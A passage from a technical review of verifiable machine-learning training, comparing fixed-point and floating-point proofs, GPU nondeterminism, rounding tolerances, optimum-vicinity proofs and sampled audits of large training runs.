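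Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how easily this happens. They copied a small image classifier during training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches with no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different minima. They could tell because the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't remove the rise.

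Training soon became much more stable. Changes made 0.5 percent of the way through had far less effect, and halfway through, only very large ones mattered. The distance between the weights also didn't grow exponentially, which it would have done if one direction had stayed unstable. The recursion can therefore help estimate drift over short stretches of training, but not over a whole run. Despite the different minima, test accuracy was between 88 and 90 percent in every training setup Kwok and colleagues compared.

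Fixed-point encoding changes almost every weight before the first step, so a fixed-point run from random weights will probably reach a different minimum from the floating-point run, even if the two are equally accurate. Fine-tuning is usually more stable because it starts from a trained model, but longer pre-training made it less stable in some of the language tasks. In the image experiments, larger batches and slower learning-rate warmup made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable.

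### Floating-point runs also differ from one another

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order of the numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total of 1.008 then rounds to 1.01.

A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads and combines their results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose the split partly by processor type. Matrix-multiplication units also round their internal totals in undocumented ways that vary between hardware generations. Machine-learning software often has a "deterministic mode", but *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes an auditable training run, notes that this mode makes a run repeatable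 only on the same hardware.

Unlike floating-point sums, fixed-point sums don't depend on the order of addition, because integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows. If the training procedure specifies every rounding, a fixed-point run produces identical weights on any machine.

To measure how hardware affects training, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. ResNet-50, an image classifier, reached 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. GPT-2, fine-tuned on Shakespeare, had a perplexity of 4.18 on two GPUs and 4.22 on the third.

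They also compared the effect of changing the GPU with that of changing the order of the training data, averaged over ten pairs of models:

| Difference between runs | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Order of training data | 133.2 | 5.3 |

Changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times further than changing the GPU, but moved the outputs only about 20 times further. Weight distance is therefore a poor guide to how differently two models behave. The published proof systems don't appear to report either distance between fixed-point and floating-point runs, so it is unclear whether their drift is closer to the first row or the second.

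### Making floating-point runs match

Srivastava and colleagues developed a way for an auditor to repeat a floating-point run exactly on a different GPU. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. The trainer gets 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs each rounding direction, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds down to 2.

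The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3, but copying the trainer's "down" would turn the auditor's result into 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for results far enough from a representable value and marks the others "ignore".

With this method, the weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs throughout training. With rounding but no log, the runs still diverged. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one in ten million logged values, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. The compressed logs took 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

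Both parties also store hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final results differ, they can use a binary search to find the first interval where the hashes disagree. For a VGG-11 step with 16 images, Srivastava and colleagues' method took 6 seconds, while the zero-knowledge proof in Kaizen's preprint took 22 minutes. However, their method requires the auditor to repeat the whole run and have access to the data and weights.

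Other researchers have removed the differences at their source. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of additions on different GPUs. *CertiSum* (2026) uses MXFP4, a format in which blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scale. *CertiSum* identifies the sums that a 32-bit floating-point total can hold exactly in any order, and uses exact routines for the rest. Like fixed point, this removes the rounding that makes order matter. The resulting training runs were identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, is also fully deterministic. A trainer with a reproducible floating-point run can at least name one exact run as the reference.

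### How much accuracy does fixed point lose?

The best direct evidence comes from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who fine-tuned MobileNet image classifiers in both fixed-point and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic:

| Dataset | Fixed point | 32-bit floating point | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases, 23 classes | 38.5% | 39.0% | −0.5 |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 79.7% | 80.4% | −0.7 |
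| Cars, 196 classes | 49.8% | 50.4% | −0.6 |

These gaps are no larger than the 0.8-point spread that Srivastava and colleagues found between GPUs, although the models and datasets were different. Fixed point did worse on all three datasets, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the two formats were equally good. The gap is therefore probably real but small. Repeated runs with different seeds would show whether it is real, but the comparison gives only one figure per format and dataset.

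Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also trained the image models with scale factors from 2¹⁵ down to 1. At 2¹⁵, accuracy was within 0.7 points of floating point, and it fell at lower scales. Their film-rating model needed a scale of only 2¹³ to match the floating-point error, and it got worse as they reduced the scale to 2¹⁰. Higher scales make their proofs much slower, so the trainer has to choose between accuracy and proving time.

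The accuracy figures come from complete fixed-point training runs, but the costs of proving those runs are estimates, and not every proof was generated. The image runs were all fine-tuning, where small changes usually matter less, so they don't show how well fixed-point training would work from random weights.

Some of the gap may come from running the finished model in fixed point rather than from drift during training. When *TeleSparse* (2025), a system for proving inference, converted models trained in floating point to fixed point at a scale of 2¹², accuracy fell from 68.7 to 67.9 percent for one classifier and from 72.2 to 71.4 percent for another. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the weights from fixed-point training in ordinary floating-point software and measuring the accuracy again.

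Other evidence is limited. Melissaris and colleagues found that fixed-point XGBoost matched the ordinary version to within statistical error, but XGBoost trains decision trees, which don't use backpropagation.

Sun and colleagues measured the performance of their proofs but didn't compare the trained models with floating-point ones, and neither did Liao and colleagues. SUMMER's abstract doesn't mention one either. Srivastava and colleagues note that Kaizen's results cover a single training step, which is too short to show drift.

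### Integer training with adjustable scales

Recent work on integer training reports good accuracy with far fewer bits, but mostly with scales that change during training. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a format "fixed-point" only if its scale is constant, and "integer" if its scale depends on the data. *Toward INT4 Fixed-Point Training via Exploring Quantization Error for Gradients* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) doesn't follow this convention, since it uses "fixed-point" for a method that adjusts the spacing between values to keep the errors in large gradients small.

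Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, store every weight, activation, gradient and momentum value as an 8-bit integer. The values in each matrix share a power-of-two scale, chosen so that the largest just fits in 8 bits. At a fixed scale of S = 256, gradients of 0.0005 and 0.00002 both round to zero, but with a shared scale of 2¹⁷ they become 66 and 3.

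| Model and dataset | 8-bit integers | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.9% |
| Larger vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 99.1% |

Shalby and colleagues took the floating-point figures from other papers and public code, so the differences may partly reflect other training choices. MobileNet lost more accuracy than the other convolutional networks. Shalby and colleagues attribute this partly to its small filters, whose weak gradients are sensitive to rounding. The transformers also lost about 3 points, and the method doesn't yet support Adam, the optimizer usually used to train such models.

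Replacing the method's stochastic rounding with deterministic rounding lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7 to 89.3 percent. The method also gives each output channel its own momentum scale instead of using one per matrix, which added 0.9 points for ResNet-18, 2.2 for MobileNetV2 and 2.7 for the small transformer. These results suggest that proofs could use fewer bits per value, but they don't show that 8 bits would be enough with a single fixed scale.

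Adjustable scales would also need extra constraints. The prover would have to show that every entry fits at the chosen scale and that at least one entry would overflow at the next finer one. Without the second condition, a dishonest prover could choose a scale so coarse that small gradients become zero. The proof would have to cover each shift by a private power of two as well.

### Which run should the trainer prove?

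A trainer can use the proved arithmetic from the start, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do. The trainer can complete the fixed-point run without a proof, check that the model is accurate enough, and then generate the proof. The released weights should be the fixed-point ones, because the final commitment contains those.

The fixed-point weights can be released in a 32-bit floating-point file without changing if their magnitudes are below 256, because the format has 24 significant bits and the scale is S = 2¹⁶. BF16 has only 8 significant bits, so converting to it would round many of the weights, which would then no longer match the commitment. Even with identical weights, floating-point software can give slightly different outputs from fixed-point inference.

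A trainer who already has a floating-point model could repeat the run in fixed point, with the same data and settings, and prove the repeat. The trainer could then release the weights from the repeat, probably with a small loss of accuracy. If the trainer releases the original weights instead, the proof doesn't show how they were trained. A dishonest trainer could train the released model on prohibited data and prove a second run without it. A verifier couldn't reliably detect this by comparing the two models, because their accuracy could be similar anyway and their weights could be far apart even if the trainer were honest.

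The trainer can also convert the finished floating-point model to fixed point and prove something about the copy. Rounding happens only once, so no weight is off by more than half a unit, and there is no drift. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), participants train their models, then convert them to integers before generating proofs. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for rewarding useful training on a blockchain, has participants train in 32-bit precision and then make a 4-bit copy, which must have a lower loss than the previous copy on a small test set. Like the loss proofs of Liang and colleagues, these methods can show how well the copy performs but not how it was trained.

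A trainer who must release the original floating-point weights and prove how they were computed needs a different kind of proof, one that either allows a limited error at each step or checks the floating-point operations themselves.

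## Does allowing for rounding error weaken the proof?

A proof that allows small errors can cover training runs whose arithmetic doesn't match the constraints exactly. But it may also let a dishonest prover choose those errors, which can add up over many steps. For some simple models, the prover can avoid this problem by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one, instead of proving each training step.

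### Exact and tolerant statements

In an exact statement, each rounding step has only one valid result, as in rounded division. Once the data, starting weights and seed are fixed, only one final model satisfies the constraints. An exact statement can still use approximations. If a public table gives an exponential that is off by 0.003 and the proof requires the table's value, the prover can't change the error.

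Requiring exactness also makes things harder for an honest prover. Solberg's Sable proves one specific integer version of a language model. Text generated by different software will generally fail its check, because one changed rounding decision changes every later token.

A tolerant statement accepts any value within a stated distance of the exact result. If a weight has a gradient of zero, an exact constraint for gradient descent keeps the weight unchanged, but a tolerance of one unit lets the prover raise it, lower it or leave it alone at every step.

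At S = 2¹⁶, a unit is only about 0.000015, but a dishonest prover who lowers a weight by one unit at each of 100,000 steps moves it by about 1.5, while the median weight in Nazemi and colleagues' language model was 0.025. Over the same number of steps on a flat loss, an honest prover's rounding errors typically add up to about 91 units, or 0.0014, roughly a thousandth of the dishonest prover's change.

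A dishonest prover can also coordinate changes across weights. If a neuron has 1,024 inputs that all equal 1, raising each of its weights by one unit raises its output by 1,024 units. After 64 such steps, the output has risen by 65,536 units, which represent a value of 1.

The tolerance must be at least as large as the rounding error in an honest computation, so low-precision arithmetic leaves more room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested this on a system that recomputes a model's activations on another device. Some malicious changes to the activations were no larger than ordinary BF16 error, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. The paper recommends at least 32-bit precision for checking inference.

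*TAO* (2025) measured how much results differ between devices when three trained networks are run honestly, and found no systematic growth in the differences from layer to layer. This is reassuring for inference, but a training run is far longer than one forward pass, and a dishonest trainer can push every error in the same direction. In the attacks tested in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), deviations in only a few training steps had little effect on the final model's performance, but frequent deviations could change the course of training substantially. Allowing for rounding error at every step permits frequent deviations, though only small ones.

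### What would limit the total error?

The total stays bounded if training is contractive, meaning each step brings two nearby runs closer together. The earlier limit on honest drift for a bowl-shaped loss then applies to tolerances too. With the same factor of 0.99 per step, a tolerance of one unit can't move a weight by more than 100 units, or 0.0015. This limit isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped everywhere.

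A proof could also limit the total deviation directly. The prover would supply the deviation at each step, and the constraints would add up the magnitudes of these deviations and check that the total stays within a limit. A limit of 1,000 units would keep the prover from directly moving a weight by more than 0.015.

However, the budget would have to allow for later steps amplifying an early deviation, which happens where the loss has negative curvature. Das and colleagues address a similar problem in proofs that themselves use approximate arithmetic. They start from the largest acceptable final error and work backwards.

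Stochastic rounding also works if a seed fixed in advance and outside the prover's control decides every rounding. Each rounding then has only one valid result, so the statement is exact again. The typical total rounding error after 100,000 steps is at most about 158 units, or 0.0024.

If the proof allows a tolerance for rounding error, fixing the starting weights and the order of the data isn't enough to stop a prover from selecting among possible final models. Early training is so sensitive to small changes that the prover could try many such changes within the tolerance and keep the model it prefers, just as it could if it were free to choose the seed.

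### The acceptance interval in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* turns the equation for a training step into an interval test. Each coordinate passes if it lies within τ = δ + ε of the exact value, where δ is the error allowed in softmax and ε is the error from fixed-point rounding. The default δ is 0.003, about 49 times the smallest increment the system can represent with its 14 fractional bits.

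If this test applies directly to the weights, it is far too loose. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for LoRA is 0.0002. A tolerance of 0.003 is 15 times larger, so the prover could reverse the update and still pass. Training on the paper's 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, over which the prover could move a weight by about 9.4.

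The designers may have meant δ to apply only to the softmax probabilities. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate would then shrink δ's effect on the weights. AdamW removes much of this protection because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. If the permitted error is larger than the true gradient, the prover can choose the gradient's sign and move the weight by about 0.0002 in either direction. Alternatively, the lookup tables may determine every value uniquely, which would leave the prover no choice, but then the proof wouldn't need an interval for softmax.

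The paper acknowledges that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee, but concludes that a prover can't exploit them because the proof enforces the bounds at every step and links the steps with hashes. This doesn't follow, because the hashes ensure that each step starts from the previous step's result, including any deviation in it, and the bounds limit each deviation but not their sum.

The tests with altered settings don't show whether allowing for rounding error weakens the proof either. The proof compares the learning rate and β₂ with a public record, so it would catch changes to them even with a very large tolerance. The researchers don't report a test in which the prover pushed weights in one direction while staying within the interval.

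They did measure the effect of δ on honest runs:

| Softmax tolerance δ | Increase in perplexity | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 2.0% | 18.7 s |
| 0.003 | 2.2% | 16.8 s |
| 0.006 | 2.9% | 15.0 s |

Halving the default tolerance increases proving time by only 11 percent. The perplexity figures measure only the accuracy an honest trainer loses, so we can't tell from them how much influence a dishonest trainer gains.

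### Proving that a model is close to the optimum

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) argue that even an exact proof of every training step can be too weak. A prover who chooses the random seed can train many models, pick one that gives the prediction the prover wants, and produce a valid proof of that run. They propose proving instead that the finished model lies within a distance ε of the mathematically optimal one.

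Nobody needs to know the optimal model to check this. The method requires a convex loss, one that never curves downwards, and adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², a common way to discourage large weights. The loss L, including the penalty, then has curvature of at least λ in every direction. In one dimension, this means that at a distance d from the minimum, the gradient is at least λd. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small distance, and the same holds for many weights:

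‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ,

where w* is the optimal model. If λ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.0005, the model is within 0.005 of the optimum. The prover commits to the model and the data, computes one gradient over the whole dataset, and proves that its length is at most λε. The proof needs no random seed, and its size doesn't depend on how long training took.

Models with similar weights also make similar predictions. For logistic regression, the predicted probability for an input x differs from the optimal model's by at most 0.25‖x‖ε. With ε = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 10, the difference is at most 0.025.

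Tan and colleagues handle rounding with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number. At S = 2¹⁶, 0.3 lies between 19,660 and 19,661 units. Multiplying by 1.5 gives bounds of 29,490 and 29,491.5, and rounding the upper bound up to 29,492 keeps the true value, 29,491.2, inside the interval. They bound the sigmoid with two sets of straight lines, one always below the curve and the other always above it. Rounding can only make the proved distance larger than necessary, so it never helps a dishonest prover.

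In tests, the proved distance from the optimum for logistic regression was between 0.0073 and 0.0084. Most of this distance probably comes from the arithmetic, mainly the sigmoid approximation. In a separate experiment on one of the datasets, ordinary floating-point calculations put every model within 0.00001 of the optimum.

### How much can the seed change?

To test the seed attack, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 logistic regression models on each of five datasets, changing only the seed. They counted the test examples for which at least one seed changed the predicted class. They repeated the count with 1,000 random models within distance ε of a nearly optimal one. They call a prediction confident if its probability is below 0.45 or above 0.55.

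| Dataset | Confident: seeds | Confident: ε = 0.05 | Confident: ε = 0.01 | Uncertain: seeds | Uncertain: ε = 0.05 | Uncertain: ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 3.7% | 0% | 0% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 10.1% |
| Bank marketing | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0% | 45.5% | 70.4% | 15.9% |
| Chess, smaller set | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 44.6% | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| Chess, larger set | 13.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 44.6% | 53.3% | 11.6% |
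| Heart disease | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0% | 48.9% | 70.4% | 15.5% |

At ε = 0.01, none of the sampled models changed a confident prediction. At ε = 0.05, uncertain predictions were easier to change than they were with the seed attack, so the method helps with uncertain predictions only if the proved distance is small.

A dishonest prover could probably change a prediction more than the random models do, because it would choose the direction that changes its target prediction the most. Even then, at ε = 0.01, the formula limits the change to less than 0.05 for most test examples, which isn't enough to flip a confident prediction. The few examples with a higher limit have no such guarantee.

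The seed results are also hard to reconcile with the floating-point experiment. Both experiments used models trained on the Adult dataset for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). If every model were within 0.00001 of the optimum, flipping a confident prediction would take an input vector with a length of about 10,000, compared with about 7 for a typical input in this dataset. The two experiments probably used different solvers or penalties. The seed attack therefore seems to depend on stopping before the model has converged, and an exact proof of a longer run might also resist it.

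### Savings and limits

Tan and colleagues compared the size of their proof statement with that of a proof covering all 1,000 epochs. They counted the operations in a Boolean circuit, which works on individual bits, and estimated the multiplications in an arithmetic circuit, which works on whole numbers.

| Model | Reduction in Boolean circuit | Reduction in arithmetic circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 245–246 times | 3.7–4.6 times |
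| Support vector machine | 368–370 times | 12.7–16.2 times |

The arithmetic figures are more relevant to proofs over finite fields. Both savings grow with the number of epochs, because only the full training proof gets longer.

Proving a logistic regression model took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. For a dataset about as large as the one that took longest, Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' protocol would take 145 hours. This comparison is rough because the two systems use different proof software. The new method also requires one party to send a lot of data, between 4 and 203 GB.

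The proved distances for support vector machines, another type of linear classifier, ranged from 0.0072 to 0.061. Three of the five were above 0.01, so they give weaker protection than the logistic regression proofs.

### What a proof of the steps still offers

Both *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* and Li and Fan aim to prove that training was done correctly. An exact proof of every step can do this however far the model is from an optimum. A closeness test may fail even when the trainer followed the agreed procedure, because stopping early to avoid overfitting or adding noise to protect privacy can leave the model far from the optimum.

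Step proofs can still be used despite the seed attack if the seed comes from outside after the trainer commits to the data and settings, as with stochastic rounding. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* allows a third party to record the commitments before training starts, but a trainer who picks the seed can still try many seeds beforehand. Even with an outside seed, the trainer could abandon an unwanted run and start again with slightly different data, so the verifier should also see how many commitments the trainer has made.

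### Deep networks

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't apply to neural networks like Kaizen's, because the networks' losses aren't convex. Without convexity, a small gradient doesn't mean that the model is close to the best one. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has its minima at −1 and 1, but its gradient is also zero at its local maximum, w = 0. A penalty with λ above 4 would make this loss convex, but it would also move the minimum to w = 0.

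For a deep network, an exact step proof shows that one run followed its instructions, but not that the model is near an optimum or that another seed would have produced similar predictions. The loss proofs of Liang and colleagues give no information about other seeds either. A trainer could measure the seed's effect by proving several runs with seeds it didn't choose and comparing their predictions, but each extra run would add proving time.

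## Can a proof check the floating-point computation itself?

Constraints over a finite field can describe floating-point arithmetic exactly, because a floating-point number consists of a few integers. But each operation takes many constraints, and a large training run has far too many operations to check them all. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang therefore propose checking a random sample.

### From floating point to constraints

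A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its significant digits. For example, 1.5 is 6 × 2⁻², with mantissa 6 and exponent −2. GPUs usually multiply numbers in BF16, which has 8 significant bits, and add the products in 32-bit floating point (FP32), which has 24. The product of two 8-bit mantissas has at most 16 bits, so FP32 holds it exactly and only the addition rounds.

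The following example has the same structure but uses only 3 bits for the inputs and 6 for the running total. It adds 1.5 × 3 to a total of 49.

1. **Split the numbers.** 1.5 is 6 × 2⁻², 3 is 6 × 2⁻¹ and 49 is 49 × 2⁰. Range checks keep the input mantissas between 4 and 7 and the total's between 32 and 63, so each number has only one valid form.
2. **Multiply.** The mantissas give 6 × 6 = 36 and the exponents add up to −3. The product is 36 × 2⁻³, or 4.5.
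3. **Align.** The total's exponent is three higher than the product's, so the prover multiplies 49 by 2³ to get 392. A lookup confirms the power of two.
4. **Add.** 392 + 36 = 428, which represents 53.5.
5. **Find the leading bit.** 428 lies between 256 and 511, so it has nine bits. Keeping six of them means dividing by 8.
6. **Round to nearest, ties to even.** The prover supplies 428 = 8 × 54 − 4. The remainder must lie between −4 and 4, and at either limit the quotient must be even. The alternative, 53 with remainder 4, fails because 53 is odd. The new total is 54.

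The range check in step 5 has to apply to the sum before rounding. If the constraints only required the final mantissa to be between 32 and 63, they would accept two different answers for some sums. For example, a sum of 506 represents 63.25 and should round to 63. But 506 is also 16 × 32 − 6, so a prover could claim 32 × 2¹, which is 64.

When two exponents are far apart, aligning the numbers exactly would take more bits than a field element can hold. Processors avoid this by keeping only three extra bits below the mantissa. The last one records whether any lower bit was nonzero, which is enough to tell a rounding tie from a value just above it. A complete circuit also needs rules for subtraction, zero, infinities and extremely small numbers.

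### How many constraints does it take?

A dot product needs only one rounding in fixed point, but in floating point every addition requires rounding. Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, describe the standard method as converting the computation to a binary circuit, which makes proving much slower as the number of bits grows. Melissaris and colleagues estimate that this takes hundreds to thousands of constraints per operation, so they chose fixed point for XGBoost.

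Newer circuits are smaller. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (2024), by Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, introduced the first circuits that fully follow IEEE 754, the floating-point standard. Each single-precision multiplication takes 64 constraints when 32,768 are proved together. The paper uses these circuits to prove that a person is inside a region without revealing where.

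*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang et al., 2025) proves inference in 64-bit floating point. The server computes each activation function normally, then proves that the result is within a small relative error of a polynomial from a public table. GELU needs only 70 table entries, and an activation takes a few thousand constraints. Because the proof allows some error, more than one output can pass. The system doesn't cover training.

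### A proposal for whole training runs

In a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer first commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights. During training, it computes Merkle roots for six arrays in every layer: the input, output, queries, keys, values and attention output. A Merkle root is the single hash at the top of a tree of hashes. It commits the trainer to a whole array, and the trainer can later reveal one entry with a short proof that it belongs there. Devices on the network also hash the messages between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the trainer didn't produce.

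When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it on GPUs and supplies the values. A virtual machine then proves that the values match the Merkle roots and that the sampled operations are correct. It has ready-made constraints for the common operations:

| Operation | Estimated constraints | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply in BF16 and add in FP32 | 90 | Matrix products |
| Look up a BF16 value | 15 | Activations and their derivatives |
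| FP32 square root | 200 | RMSNorm, Adam |
| FP32 division | 200 | Normalisation, Adam |
| FP32 exponential or logarithm | 250 | Softmax, cross-entropy |
| Open one Merkle entry | 1,500 | Linking values to commitments |

A 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values, so the activation table can list every input. The table then needs no interpolation and no rule for inputs outside its range, but every row must match what the GPU computes.

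Of the 90 constraints, 30 to 50 are for the multiplication and 40 to 60 are for the addition. They apply to a GPU that rounds to nearest after each addition. Real matrix units differ in how they order and round their sums, so each type of processor needs its own constraints.

### The backward pass and Adam

An appendix to the proposal follows one training step with square loss and plain gradient descent. The calculation is the same as in the earlier two-layer example, except that ReLU also applies to the output and each layer runs on its own machine. Machine 1 sends its activations to machine 2, which later sends back the gradient with respect to them. Both machines commit to their activations, gradients and new weights.

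The appendix describes the check for one entry of the forward pass. The proof opens a row of inputs and a column of weights, recomputes their dot product one multiply-and-add at a time, and compares the result with the committed output. It then looks up the ReLU value and confirms that it appears in the recorded network message.

Each entry of a weight gradient is also a dot product, so the same method works if the trainer has committed to the gradients involved. The estimated hashing overhead covers only the six forward arrays per layer, although the protocol also requires commitments to gradients, weights and optimizer state.

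The proposal provides the square root and division that Adam needs, but no worked update. To check one weight, the proof would open the old weight, its gradient and the two averages. It would then update the averages, take the root, add ε, divide, and compare the result with the new weight. FP32 can represent numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸, so small squared gradients are less likely to round to zero than in fixed point.

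The square root and the division alone take 400 constraints per weight. The proposal's main example, the language model Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights, so checking every weight would take at least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ constraints. That is six times the proposal's estimate for a whole step, so the auditor would have to sample Adam's updates too.

### Why sample matrix products?

One matrix product in Llama multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, which takes 550 billion multiply-and-adds. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints.

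Sumcheck avoids this work in fixed point, but it relies on exact sums. In the small example, the processor stores 54 instead of 53.5. A sumcheck over a field would almost certainly reject this honest result, because it treats an error of 0.5 like any other error. Fixed point needs only one remainder per entry to account for rounding, but in floating point the prover would need one for each of the 16,384 additions that produce an entry, so sumcheck would no longer avoid the work.

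The auditor instead picks k random entries after the trainer has committed to the result. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, one pick misses the errors with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. To keep this below 10⁻²⁰ when 1 percent of the entries are wrong, k must satisfy

0.99ᵏ ≤ 10⁻²⁰, so k ≥ 20 ln 10 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 4,582.1.

The proposal approximates −ln 0.99 as 0.01, so its figure of 4,605 entries is slightly larger than necessary. Checking that many entries of the Llama product takes about 7 billion constraints, roughly 7,000 times fewer than checking every entry.

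Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full forward and backward pass needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which would take about 7 hours to prove on 1,024 GPUs. That estimate is for only 2,048 tokens, while large language models usually train on millions of tokens per step. Each weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens, so with 4 million tokens, a sampled gradient entry would need about 2,000 times as many multiply-and-adds. The whole proof would take about 60 times as long, unless the auditor also sampled parts of the batch.

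### What sampling misses

Sampling can miss errors of any size if they occur in only a few places, unlike a rounding tolerance, which allows errors everywhere but keeps them small. Suppose a trainer secretly changes about 27,000 weights, or 0.01 percent of a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, during one update. Even if the auditor checks that update, a sample of 4,605 entries will miss all the changes 63 percent of the time. Checking later steps won't expose the changes, because those steps start from the altered weights and can be computed correctly.

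The auditor also checks only a random sample of the steps. If 1 percent of the steps are wrong, a sample of 1,000 misses all the wrong ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If only one step in 100,000 is wrong, a sample of that size has a 1 percent chance of including it. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ therefore applies to one matrix that the auditor checks, not to the whole run.

Detection is weaker for attention. Fast attention software never stores the matrix of scores, so the proof must recompute each sampled output from the whole sequence. To limit this work, the proposal samples only 500 outputs. If 1 percent of all the attention outputs are wrong, the sample has about a 0.7 percent chance of including none of the wrong ones.

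An honest trainer can also fail a check, because processors occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting a fault, and a single such error looks the same as deliberate tampering. The proposal's estimate is roughly 100 to 1,000 of these errors in a run the size of Llama's.

### Repeatable execution

The trainer must be able to rerun a challenged step and reproduce the committed values bit for bit. Since the order of additions affects floating-point results, the training software has to fix that order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs:

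| Sequence length | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention. In these tests, the GPUs divided the stored weights among themselves but did not split up each matrix product. Large runs often split the products too, which requires more communication within each layer. The settings that make this communication repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64 or 89 percent. The researchers haven't measured how much this would slow a complete run, and they suggest writing custom software to avoid the loss.

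### What has been measured, and what is new?

The proposal mixes measurements with estimates, and it doesn't yet include a working proof system.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6–8.2% slower training | Measured on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| 64% or 89% less bandwidth | Measured in communication tests |
| 0.5–1.5% overhead for Merkle roots | Estimated, assuming a faster program than the one tested |
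| 90 constraints per multiply-and-add | Estimated, with a range of 50–150 |
| 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumed from existing proof software |
| 7 hours to prove a step | Calculated from the constraint count and proving speed |
| $326,000 to audit a $100 million run | Calculated for an assumed mix of small and large checks |
| Working prototype in about 36 months | Forecast |

zkDL and Kaizen both report zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for networks with ten million parameters, using fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their outlook that nobody has demonstrated such a proof with at least a million parameters, which is wrong if taken literally. In their fuller description, the problem is limited to a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The goal is a transformer with at least a million parameters whose proved gradients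 match the GPU's bit for bit.

The narrower claim fits the published work. The training proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, and Riasi and colleagues cover floating-point inference but not the backward pass.

### Sumcheck with rounded numbers

A sumcheck that tolerates rounding might replace the sampling of matrix products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could reduce their main proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of sumcheck that works directly with real or complex numbers.

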